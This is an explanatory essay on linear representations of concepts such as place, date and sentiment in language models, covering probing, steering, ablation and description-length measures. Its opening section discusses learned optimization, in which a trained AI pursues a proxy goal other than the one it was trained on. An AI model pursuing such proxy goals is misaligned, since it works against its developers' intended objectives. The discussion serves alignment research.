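# Linear representations of abstract concepts in pretrained models, and whether they make abstract goals easy to learn

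## The argument from evolution, and what "linear" and "cheap" mean

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers first pretrain the network on a vast body of text, using a procedure called gradient descent to change the weights little by little in the direction that improves its predictions of the next word. They usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples or rewards.

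Researchers find many abstract properties, such as truth and geographical position, in the numbers that a pretrained network computes on the way to a prediction, although nobody put them there. Often the property rises or falls along one fixed direction, so a weighted sum of the numbers recovers it. The conjecture that networks encode properties in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work aims to interpret or control models. A narrower debate is about whether training can easily make a model pursue an abstract property that it already encodes. This debate grew out of an argument about natural selection.

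### Proxy drives and the reach of the genome

Natural selection roughly favours organisms that get their genes into later generations, counting the copies that relatives carry. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Humans are the product of a very long period of such selection, yet few of them care how common their genes become. They want food, company, sex and freedom from pain, which went along with reproductive success in ancestral environments. These motives are proxy drives, and they can outlast the correlation that produced them. SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book of the same name. Selection favoured a taste for calorie-rich food, but people prefer ice cream to honeyed and salted bear fat, which is denser in calories, and some deliberately eat the artificial sweetener sucralose.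 According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book's lesson is that developers who keep selecting AIs for friendly responses may not end up with friendly AIs.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) works out the analogy for machine learning. Gradient descent selects a network for its score on a training objective. If the resulting network pursues anything at all, it may pursue something that merely accompanied a high score. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but did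 not expect the analogy to withstand close scrutiny. That seems the right weight to give it, since one case can show that selection for an outcome sometimes produces agents with other aims, but not how often.

How much of the argument from evolution applies to machines depends on why selection produced proxies. One reason is that a reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late to shape an animal's behaviour. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* points out that brains reward food, warmth and play instead. Another reason is that pursuing reproduction directly would take a lot of computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should not stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

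Another proposal that bears directly on linear representations concerns how a genome could refer to a learned concept. In a 2022 essay, *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner argues that the genome cannot directly specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, family or cheating on a partner. Sensory nerves end in much the same places from one body to the next, so a genome can specify a circuit that connects a sweet taste or a painful pressure to a reaction. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces, wired to the cells that carry signals out of the retina. But each brain has to learn the concept of death, and where the concept ends up depends on what that brain has experienced. Congenitally blind people develop markedly different functional areas, so a genetic circuit wired to the spot where sighted people represent the concept "person" would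 be wired to the wrong place in a blind person's brain.

For reproductive fitness the obstacle was even greater, because early humans had no such concept for a circuit to locate. Their senses gave them no evidence that DNA existed, so for them to want to spread their genes, the genome would have had to encode a complete model of DNA. A model of food or pain, by contrast, "can be very short", as Hubinger and colleagues put it, because the senses supply most of it.

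Turner put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%. Some commenters on the essay found this far too confident. One argued that brains grew on top of older regulatory systems that already tracked hunger, danger and mates, so the genome could tie new learning to those internal bodily signals instead of starting from raw sensation. Another argued that a crude innate detector can pick out the right learned circuit during a critical period and then hand over to it, as when a young bird imprints on its mother. Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, likewise treats linking learned concepts to innate reactions as a problem that evolution had to solve and did solve. These objections weaken the claim of impossibility, but much of the difficulty remains, because each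 proposed route reaches the concept through a bodily or sensory signal that correlates with it, and the route can fail when that correlation breaks down.

### The optimistic reply, split into four claims

A pretrained model represents the abstract concepts before anyone trains it towards an outcome. Later training therefore only has to connect the model's behaviour to one of them, and gradient descent could do that about as easily for an abstract concept as for a sensory cue.

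The contrast with evolution is real as far as it goes. A genome has to be in place before the brain learns anything, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network whose concepts already exist. Hubinger and colleagues themselves observed that selection shapes a brain only through the "information funnel" of DNA, while deep learning sets the weights directly. But the reply answers the difficulty about reference and leaves the toe-stubbing difficulty alone, since a system that aims at a remote outcome must still work out which present actions serve it. It also runs together several claims that call for different evidence:

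1. A simple readout can decode the concept from the pretrained model.
2. The model uses the concept when it produces its output.
3. New training prefers the concept to a surface cue that fits the training data equally well.
4. What training attaches to the concept is a goal, meaning an outcome that the system's choices promote across varied situations.

A model could pass any of these tests and fail the next. A readout may succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores. An agent may represent both "red" and "door", and use both to find its way around, while its rewards favour neither. Which one it learns to pursue then depends on its inductive bias, meaning its preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Some evidence about this bias comes from image models. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks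 given two equally predictive features typically favoured the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. That finding supports the optimist's case only if the abstract concept is the easier one to decode.

Having a goal takes more than detecting the concept it involves. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without aiming at anything. Similarly, a classifier that flags false statements detects truth but does nothing to bring it about.

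Text models can't taste or see, so experiments on them use surface features of text in place of sensory cues. A surface feature is anything a reader could detect with little processing, such as a given word or the length of a sentence. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) paired the sentiment of a text with features such as the number of spaces and the choice between "film" and "movie". The analogy is loose, because evolution built a reward around sweetness and no developer builds one around the word "movie". The two kinds of cue are alike only in being easy to detect, and anything text experiments show about proxy drives depends on that similarity.

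### Directions, probes and edits

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer, or stage of processing, for a given input. Real activations hold thousands of numbers, but the invented ones below have three, which is enough to show the methods. Suppose a network reads four film reviews and produces the activations in the second column.

| Review | Activation h | Probe score | Activation after ablation |
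|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, short | (5, 5, 0) | 15.5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Favourable, long | (3, 5, 2) | 9.5 | (−0.48, 0.36, 2) |
| Unfavourable, short | (2, 1, 0) | −9.5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Unfavourable, long | (0, 1, 2) | −15.5 | (−0.48, 0.36, 2) |

The favourable reviews average (4, 5, 1) and the unfavourable ones (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4, 0), the difference-of-means direction for favourable sentiment. A direction is a fixed vector like this, along which a property increases or decreases. Moving along this one does not change the third number, which tracks length.

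A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from the activations of a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes w·h + b. It multiplies each number in the activation h by the corresponding weight in w, adds the products, and adds a constant b. Training normally chooses w and b to minimise mistakes, but the difference of means can also serve as w. With w = (3, 4, 0) and b = −19.5, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, the short favourable review scores 3×5 + 4×5 + 0×0 − 19.5 = 15.5. A positive score means "favourable", and the probe classifies all four reviews correctly.

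Steering means adding a vector to an activation while the network runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If a researcher adds (3, 4, 0) to the activation of the short unfavourable review, (2, 1, 0), the result is (5, 5, 0), which is the activation of the short favourable one. The later layers then process the unfavourable review as they would the favourable one.

Ablating a direction removes each activation's component along it. We first scale the direction to length 1, which turns (3, 4, 0) into u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and then replace each activation h with h − (h·u)u. For (5, 5, 0), h·u is 7, and subtracting 7u leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0). The short unfavourable review ends up at the same point, as the last column of the table shows. The network can then no longer distinguish the two reviews by sentiment, though it can still distinguish short reviews from long ones.

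The example also shows why a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If the later layers used only the third number, the probe would be just as accurate, and steering would still move the probe's score from −9.5 to 15.5, but the network's output would not change. Testing whether the model uses the information therefore requires measuring how interventions such as steering affect its behaviour. Real activations are also far messier than those in the example. Two reviews that differ in sentiment also differ in many other ways, so ablating one direction rarely makes their activations identical, and a large steering vector can push a network into a state that no ordinary text produces.

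Lee and colleagues separate three things that researchers may mean when they call a concept linear. They may mean that a linear probe can measure it, that adding a vector can change it, or that the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", lie in a shared subspace (a flat slice of the space of possible activations). In the invented example all three hold, because every matched pair differs by exactly (3, 4, 0). A theoretical result unifies the three senses, but Lee and colleagues stress that it covers only the last layer of a network.

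They also distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that networks represent some features this way. Known counterexamples count against the strong hypothesis, while the weak one is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They propose tying each claim to a particular model, a place in the network, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The older GloVe word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, show why this matters. Adding and subtracting these vectors reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but accuracy fell below 30% on a larger set. A claim such as "this model represents truth linearly" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which statements and which layer.

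### Four senses of "cheap"

In the optimistic reply, "easy" or "cheap" could mean that attaching behaviour to an existing concept takes few labelled examples, few changed parameters, few training steps, or a short description length, measured in bits. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. For example, a training run can pass over the same fifty examples for thousands of steps, and a single step on one example can alter every weight in the network.

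Parameter count is the least informative measure, because a linear probe that detects the word "the" has as many parameters as one that detects whether a statement is true. In a model whose activations hold 4,096 numbers, each probe has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and one constant). The probes differ in how many examples it takes to find the right parameter values.

A rough calculation shows where that difference comes from. Suppose that within each class, each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages of the two classes lie a distance g apart. With n examples of each class, the estimated difference-of-means direction contains a random error whose squared length is, on average, 2 × 4,096 / n. The error is as long as the true direction when n = 8,192 / g², and it shrinks with more examples. This takes 32 examples per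 class for g = 16 and 512 for g = 4. The formula has no term for how abstract the concept is. A concept can be learned from few examples if the model holds its two classes far apart relative to the noise. The optimist therefore needs pretraining to have separated true statements from false ones about as widely as it separates texts with "the" from texts without it, and whether it has must be measured.

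Description length is one way to measure this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes a setup in which Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of inputs, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels. If a label can take K values and Bob knows nothing else, she must send log₂ K bits per label. If the activations reveal the labels, she can send fewer bits by using a prequential, or online, code.

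Alice sends a first block of labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each. Both of them then train the same classifier on that block, from the same starting point, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are nearly free. They retrain on everything sent so far and go on in this way to the end:

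L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the classifier trained on blocks 1 to i, and the sum runs over all the later blocks.

Sending sixteen yes-or-no labels without any learning takes 16 bits. Now suppose the labels are sent in blocks of four, four and eight, and the classifier is trained on the earlier blocks before each new one. If the property is easy to read, the classifier might give each correct label a probability of 0.8 after the first block and 0.95 after the second, for a total of 4 + 1.3 + 0.6, or about 5.9 bits. For a harder property, it might still be guessing at 0.5 after the first block and reach only 0.6 after the second, for a total of 4 + 4 + 5.9, or about 13.9 bits. Both classifiers might be equally accurate after ten thousand examples, but the code is longer for the one that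 learns more slowly. The code can even be longer than sending the labels with no learning, because a classifier that overfits a small block makes confident mistakes on the next. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) note this about some of their own figures in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*.

Voita and Titov showed that accuracy alone can hide differences of this kind. They trained probes on ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a control task that gave every word type a random tag, so the probe could succeed only by memorising words. At ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags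 (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their description length was still greater, at 302 kilobits against 173.

An alternative, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to transmit the classifier's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the prequential code gave much tighter estimates. In Voita and Titov's table, the variational code lengths are somewhat shorter, but the two codes agree on which labels are easier to read, which is what matters for comparing concepts.

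These bits cover less than the bits in the argument from evolution. For an innate wish to spread one's genes, the genome would have had to encode both the concept of DNA and its connection to behaviour. The prequential code takes the pretrained activations as given, so it counts only the bits needed to read out a concept the model has already learned in pretraining.

Lovering and colleagues use the code to define extractability, which is how little data and effort a classifier needs to read a feature from a pretrained model. A classifier may be able to detect from a sentence representation both that the word "dog" occurs and that "dog" is the subject of "run", but it will learn the first sooner, and the first will have a shorter description length. Voita and Titov followed ordinary probing practice by freezing the pretrained model and training only the probe, whereas Lovering and colleagues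 let every weight in the network change. Their figure therefore measures how easily fine-tuning extracts a feature, which is closer to the claim in the optimistic reply than a measurement on frozen activations would be.

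## Decoding places and dates from a model's activations

Geography provides some of the best-known evidence for the first of the four claims, that a simple readout can decode an abstract concept from a pretrained model. The letters in "Caspian Sea" don't indicate where the sea is, so a network whose activations encode its location must have learned it from other text. Places and dates also have exact values, so researchers can measure how far off a readout is.

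### Six sets of names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected about 187,000 names and headlines in six datasets. Three contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City, ranging from seas to individual schools and bridges. The other three contain historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They dropped places from the world dataset if their Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, to leave out obscure names.

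They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and saved the activations at the name's last token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit). For each layer they fitted a linear probe on some of the names and tested it on the rest. The target here is a number instead of a yes or no, so the probe is a regression. It uses the weights W that minimise

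‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds one row of activations per name and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term penalises errors. The second keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of them to memorise its training names.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of guessing the average for every name. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that only matches guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The R² values below come from a layer 60% of the way through each model.

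| Dataset | Names | R², linear, 7B | R², linear, 70B | R², nonlinear, 70B | Proximity error, 70B | Same, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
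| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, could have detected a position that was encoded nonlinearly, but it hardly improved on the linear probe. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the early layers add information that a linear probe cannot read from the name's input vectors.

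Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name barely changed the probe's accuracy. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing the name in capitals lowered it. For headlines, the probe worked better on the full stop after the headline than on its last word, which suggests the model stores a summary of the sentence there.

### Held-out countries and single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score well even if the model represents no map. Suppose the activations contain only an on-off feature for each country. A latitude probe can then give the feature for France a weight of 46 and the feature for Kenya a weight of 0, the approximate latitudes of their centres. The probe places every French town at 46 degrees north, which is nearly right, but the layout of the countries exists only in the probe's weights.

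To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country, state, borough or period left out. The last two columns of the table show the result as a proximity error, the fraction of other names whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the right name's predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For places in the world, the error more than doubled but stayed well below chance, while for places in New York it came close to chance. Probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own geometry and the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of membership features cutting across national borders could produce the same pattern.

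Leaving out a type of thing, such as natural landmarks or books, raised the error less. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on world places, but from 0.159 to 0.271 on songs, films and books. So a single latitude direction works fairly well for both cities and lakes.

They also looked for single neurons whose weights point along the probe's direction, and found some whose values track location or date across all types of names. In the 7B model, they set one such "time neuron" to different values while the model completed sentences saying that a given work "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict dates, but it comes from only three examples. When they set the same neuron to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits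 of a year. Most of the others were parts of titles, so the neuron may have as much to do with popular culture as with time.

### Marcus's objection

An early version of the paper's abstract used the phrase "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected that description. He argued that texts mention Dallas and Austin together because both are in Texas, and that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is not a map. He pointed to studies from 2009 and 2017 that had recovered rough geography from text with much simpler methods. His collaborator Ernie Davis noticed that the published map put a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis bet at "very long odds" that the model would not use the misplaced position if asked for the distance from one of those cities to a correctly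 placed one. That would mean the model is not using the map.

Gurnee and Tegmark had answered part of this objection in their paper, noting that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had probed small language models and judged their geographic information limited. In a later version of their abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark claim only "basic ingredients of a world model". The cities in the Atlantic may also be the probe's mistake rather than the model's. If a regression cannot determine whether a name belongs to an English or an American town, it will reduce its squared error by predicting a longitude in between, which is in the ocean.

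But Davis's main point still holds. A probe trained on thousands of correct answers can construct a quantity that the network never computes or uses.

Davis also complained that the map ran from −180 to 180 degrees of longitude, with no sign that the two ends meet. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post, avoids that problem by training a linear probe on positions in three-dimensional space:

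x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ, z = sin φ

where φ is latitude, θ is longitude and the Earth's radius is 1. Using activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe missed by 535 miles on average, measured in a straight line through the Earth. That is roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. The test was somewhat easier than the original, because the post's author had removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks for which the model could not name the right country.

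Linear probes can recover both latitude and longitude and the x and y coordinates of the globe, even though x and y are nonlinear functions of latitude and longitude and so can't be computed as a weighted sum of them. The most likely explanation is that the activations contain many features related to position, which a probe can combine into whichever coordinates its training labels specify. Recovering a globe therefore does not show that the network represents the Earth as round.

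### The same maps from word statistics

Marcus's argument implies that simpler text statistics should support the same decoding. The first of two relevant controls repeats the probe on a network with random weights. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovered the coordinates of Manhattan intersections from a trained transformer with an R² of 0.988, while an untrained copy gave 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. Training clearly made the coordinates much easier to decode, but an R² of 0.5 alone would not have been evidence that the network had learned anything.

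The second control replaces the network's activations with static word vectors such as GloVe's, which take no account of context. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran it on Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which capture the associations of a particular place or person, so that nothing has to work out which Washington a name refers to. On the names that every method covered, the results were:

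| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, whole entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (small language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
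| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word associations alone therefore account for about half the variance, and for most of it once the right entry is supplied. Barenholtz also found that the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places to the names of American universities such as "purdue". Together, such words allow a probe to estimate a place's longitude, although none of them specifies it.

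A high R² requires little geographic detail. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than the largest Llama-2 model achieves. Most of Llama's advantage over GloVe comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country, the correlation between decoded and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe, and within a century no method meaningfully ordered people by date of death. Results on held-out countries had hinted at a geometry that doesn't depend on the places used to train the probe, but when Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse on the missing continent than guessing the average.

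Barenholtz also found evidence that Llama encodes some local geography beyond which country a place is in. He removed from its activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Only part of this local geography overlaps with the static vectors. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack a model of the world. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and the Wikipedia vectors had an advantage because each name was already matched to the right entry.

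Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain so much geography. They assume that how often two place names occur together, relative to how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places. They prove that the main directions of variation in word vectors are then long waves across the map, and that a weighted sum of a few waves approximates a linear coordinate such as latitude. In data on the 48 contiguous US states, the leading patterns in both word vectors and a language model's activations resembled the predicted waves. Deleting some co-occurrences changes the geometry little, because many other words also carry regional or seasonal information.

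A commenter on the globe post remarked that these findings can be read in two ways. If word vectors "obviously" contain no world model, decoding a map from a language model proves little. But if the map does prove something, we should credit word vectors with more of a world model too. The optimistic reply about training depends less on where the direction came from than on whether it still tracks the property when the usual associations fail. If a "northern" direction is made up of northern associations, a behaviour attached to it would go wrong on a place whose associations are misleading, much as a proxy drive does. Barenholtz recommends testing this with items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest.

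### Whether models use the coordinates

Several studies edited activations to test whether models use the information decoded from them. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama-3-8B questions such as whether one person was born before another. They found a direction that predicted birth year, shifted the second person's activation along it, and counted how often the answer flipped. Answers about birth and death years flipped far more often than when they shifted the activation in a random direction. The gap was smaller for latitude. The model was also barely better than chance at comparing latitudes (56% correct with the best prompt, against about 75% for years), even though linear regression could decode latitude well.

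The directions that do affect answers may represent something less specific than the properties they are named after. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, also changed answers by editing single directions for properties such as birth year, but the edits had large side effects, which suggests that some of these directions encode something like "a large number". *More than Correlation* (2023) found that sharpening the geographic information in a model's activations made it better at predicting a city's country, and blurring that information made it worse. This shows that the model uses geographic information, but a feature for country membership would be enough to explain the result.

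Evidence on positions in described scenes is also mixed. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) moved an object's encoded position along three spatial axes, which changed the direction the model named for it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) decoded the spatial variables in its reasoning tasks with an R² of at most 0.40. Decoding became much worse in the final layers, and the variables only weakly influenced the model's decisions.

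*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tested how such a map affects later training. It trained small transformers on tasks about cities identified by number, then fine-tuned them on a further task. Feeding each city's true coordinates into the network throughout both stages raised the score for generalisation after fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.90. When the coordinates were shuffled among the cities, the network still learned the fine-tuning examples, but its generalisation score stayed at 0.17. A correct map can therefore help a network generalise what it learns in fine-tuning, as the optimist's argument requires. But the experimenters supplied the map themselves, and they did not test whether the network would still use it when a surface cue was also available.

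## Editing the sentiment direction

The studies of places and dates mostly measured what a probe can decode. For sentiment, meaning how favourable or unfavourable a text is, researchers have also edited the direction to see whether the model's output changes.

### One unit in a network trained on reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is usually one character. They used a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, in this case 4,096 numbers. One of those numbers tracked sentiment. Applying a threshold to it classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When they held the number at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, it wrote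 favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a favourable sentence.

With as few as a dozen labelled examples, a linear classifier on this network's 4,096 numbers matched earlier sentiment systems trained on thousands. But the network was trained only on reviews, which made sentiment unusually important to its predictions. The classifier's accuracy also hardly rose after about ten examples on a big set of Yelp business reviews. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only common words and phrases.

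### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small transformers trained on general text. They built short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", which the model had to continue with a verdict on the film. From the activations at about sixty adjectives, half of them positive, they calculated a direction in five ways:

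- The difference of means and a linear probe both use the labels.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without seeing the labels, and the direction runs from one centre to the other.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the line along which the activations vary most, again without labels.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction whose replacement most changes the model's answer.

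In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions found by different methods had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.024. Two of the methods found the direction without labels, which shows that sentiment is the main way these activations differ. The word lists made this easier, since words like "superb" and "dreadful" differ in little besides sentiment.

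To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues replaced an activation's component along it with the component from a review of the opposite sentiment:

h_new = h − (h·u)u + (h′·u)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, h is the original activation, and h′ is the activation from the other review. In the invented example of four film reviews, this edit turns the activation for the short unfavourable review into the one for the short favourable review, as steering did. In steering, the researcher chooses how far to move the activation, but here the distance comes from a value the model computed for a real input.

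The table shows results for Pythia-1.4b at whichever layer worked best. An answer counts as flipped if the model switched from preferring a positive verdict to a negative one, or the reverse. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of sentences and phrases from real film reviews, none of which were used to find the directions.

| Method | Template reviews flipped | SST phrases flipped | Shift in SST preference |
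|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The last column shows the average change in the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative". This gap can change a lot without changing the model's answer. Every method beat the random direction by a wide margin, so the model uses something close to this direction when it judges real reviews. But the four simpler methods left more than 80% of answers unchanged.

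### What the model loses without it

Tigges and colleagues also ablated the direction. They took SST reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%; chance was 50%. Removing the DAS directions from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, eliminating 76% of the model's advantage over chance. Removing random directions lowered it by less than one percentage point.

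Much of this loss came from punctuation. When they ablated the direction only at commas, accuracy fell 18 points to 82%, nearly half of the full effect, although they had not selected reviews with commas in any particular place. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma's activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more. So almost everything the commas contributed to the task seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

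Another experiment traced how sentiment gets there. Each prompt was a short story in which, for example, John hates parties and Mark loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the model must say how John feels. A transformer moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. The experimenters held fixed which tokens each head drew on and swapped parts of the story for their opposites. Swapping only the phrases about parties reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, swapping only the commas after them by 37%, and swapping both by 75%. Other heads then copied the information from the comma to the second mention of John's name and to the word "feels".

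The full stops after these phrases mattered more when irrelevant text followed. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases themselves when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 tokens of it. Full stops were also informative in Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines.

### Word valence or meaning

A comma is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so any sentiment the model stores there must summarise the words before it. The summary could still be crude. A model that merely averaged the words' valences, meaning how pleasant each word is by itself, would classify most reviews correctly.

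In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the direction mostly tracks single words. Tigges and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the tokens with the most extreme values, and its judgments matched the direction for 78% to 89% of them, depending on the method. Later layers adjust for context. In 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", the value at the negated word crossed to the other side of the average between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases. Edits transferred best from the template to real reviews near the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues note that other work also finds that sentiment effects peak there and decline towards the final layers, so the last-layer theory that unifies the three senses of "linear" does not explain them.

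Sarcasm is a harder test because it uses positive words to express a negative meaning. *Emo-H2A* (2026) placed the same positive remark after a favourable or an adverse situation, in 200 sets of sentences. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the valence decoded at the main positive word was 0.22 lower on average after the adverse situation, and Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar drop. The decoded valence is therefore not a fixed value for each word. But a running average of valence would also fall after an adverse situation, so the drop doesn't show that the model recognised the sarcasm.

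The best evidence that models do more than add up the valence of individual words comes from prompts that differ only in a number. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied directions for particular emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, has no more pain and wants help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two, but in late layers the "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose. A sum of word valences could not produce this result because the cheerful words are the same in both prompts. The late layers must have combined the dose with information about the drug. The paper includes only a handful of such templates.

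Another limit is that a single score can give the same value to a review that praises the acting but criticizes the plot and a review with no opinion. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) studied labelled texts instead of activations and found a single polarity score less reliable where the labels included opposed emotions. In one dataset, 33% of the multi-label judgements that included sadness also included a positive emotion.

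A single direction also leaves out much of the difference between a model's activations on a favourable text and on an unfavourable one. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences, including children and specialists. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between good and bad pointed almost the same way for every tone and audience, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. For individual pairs of texts, however, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The remainder was partly systematic, because a classifier could use it to identify the tone or audience more often than chance.

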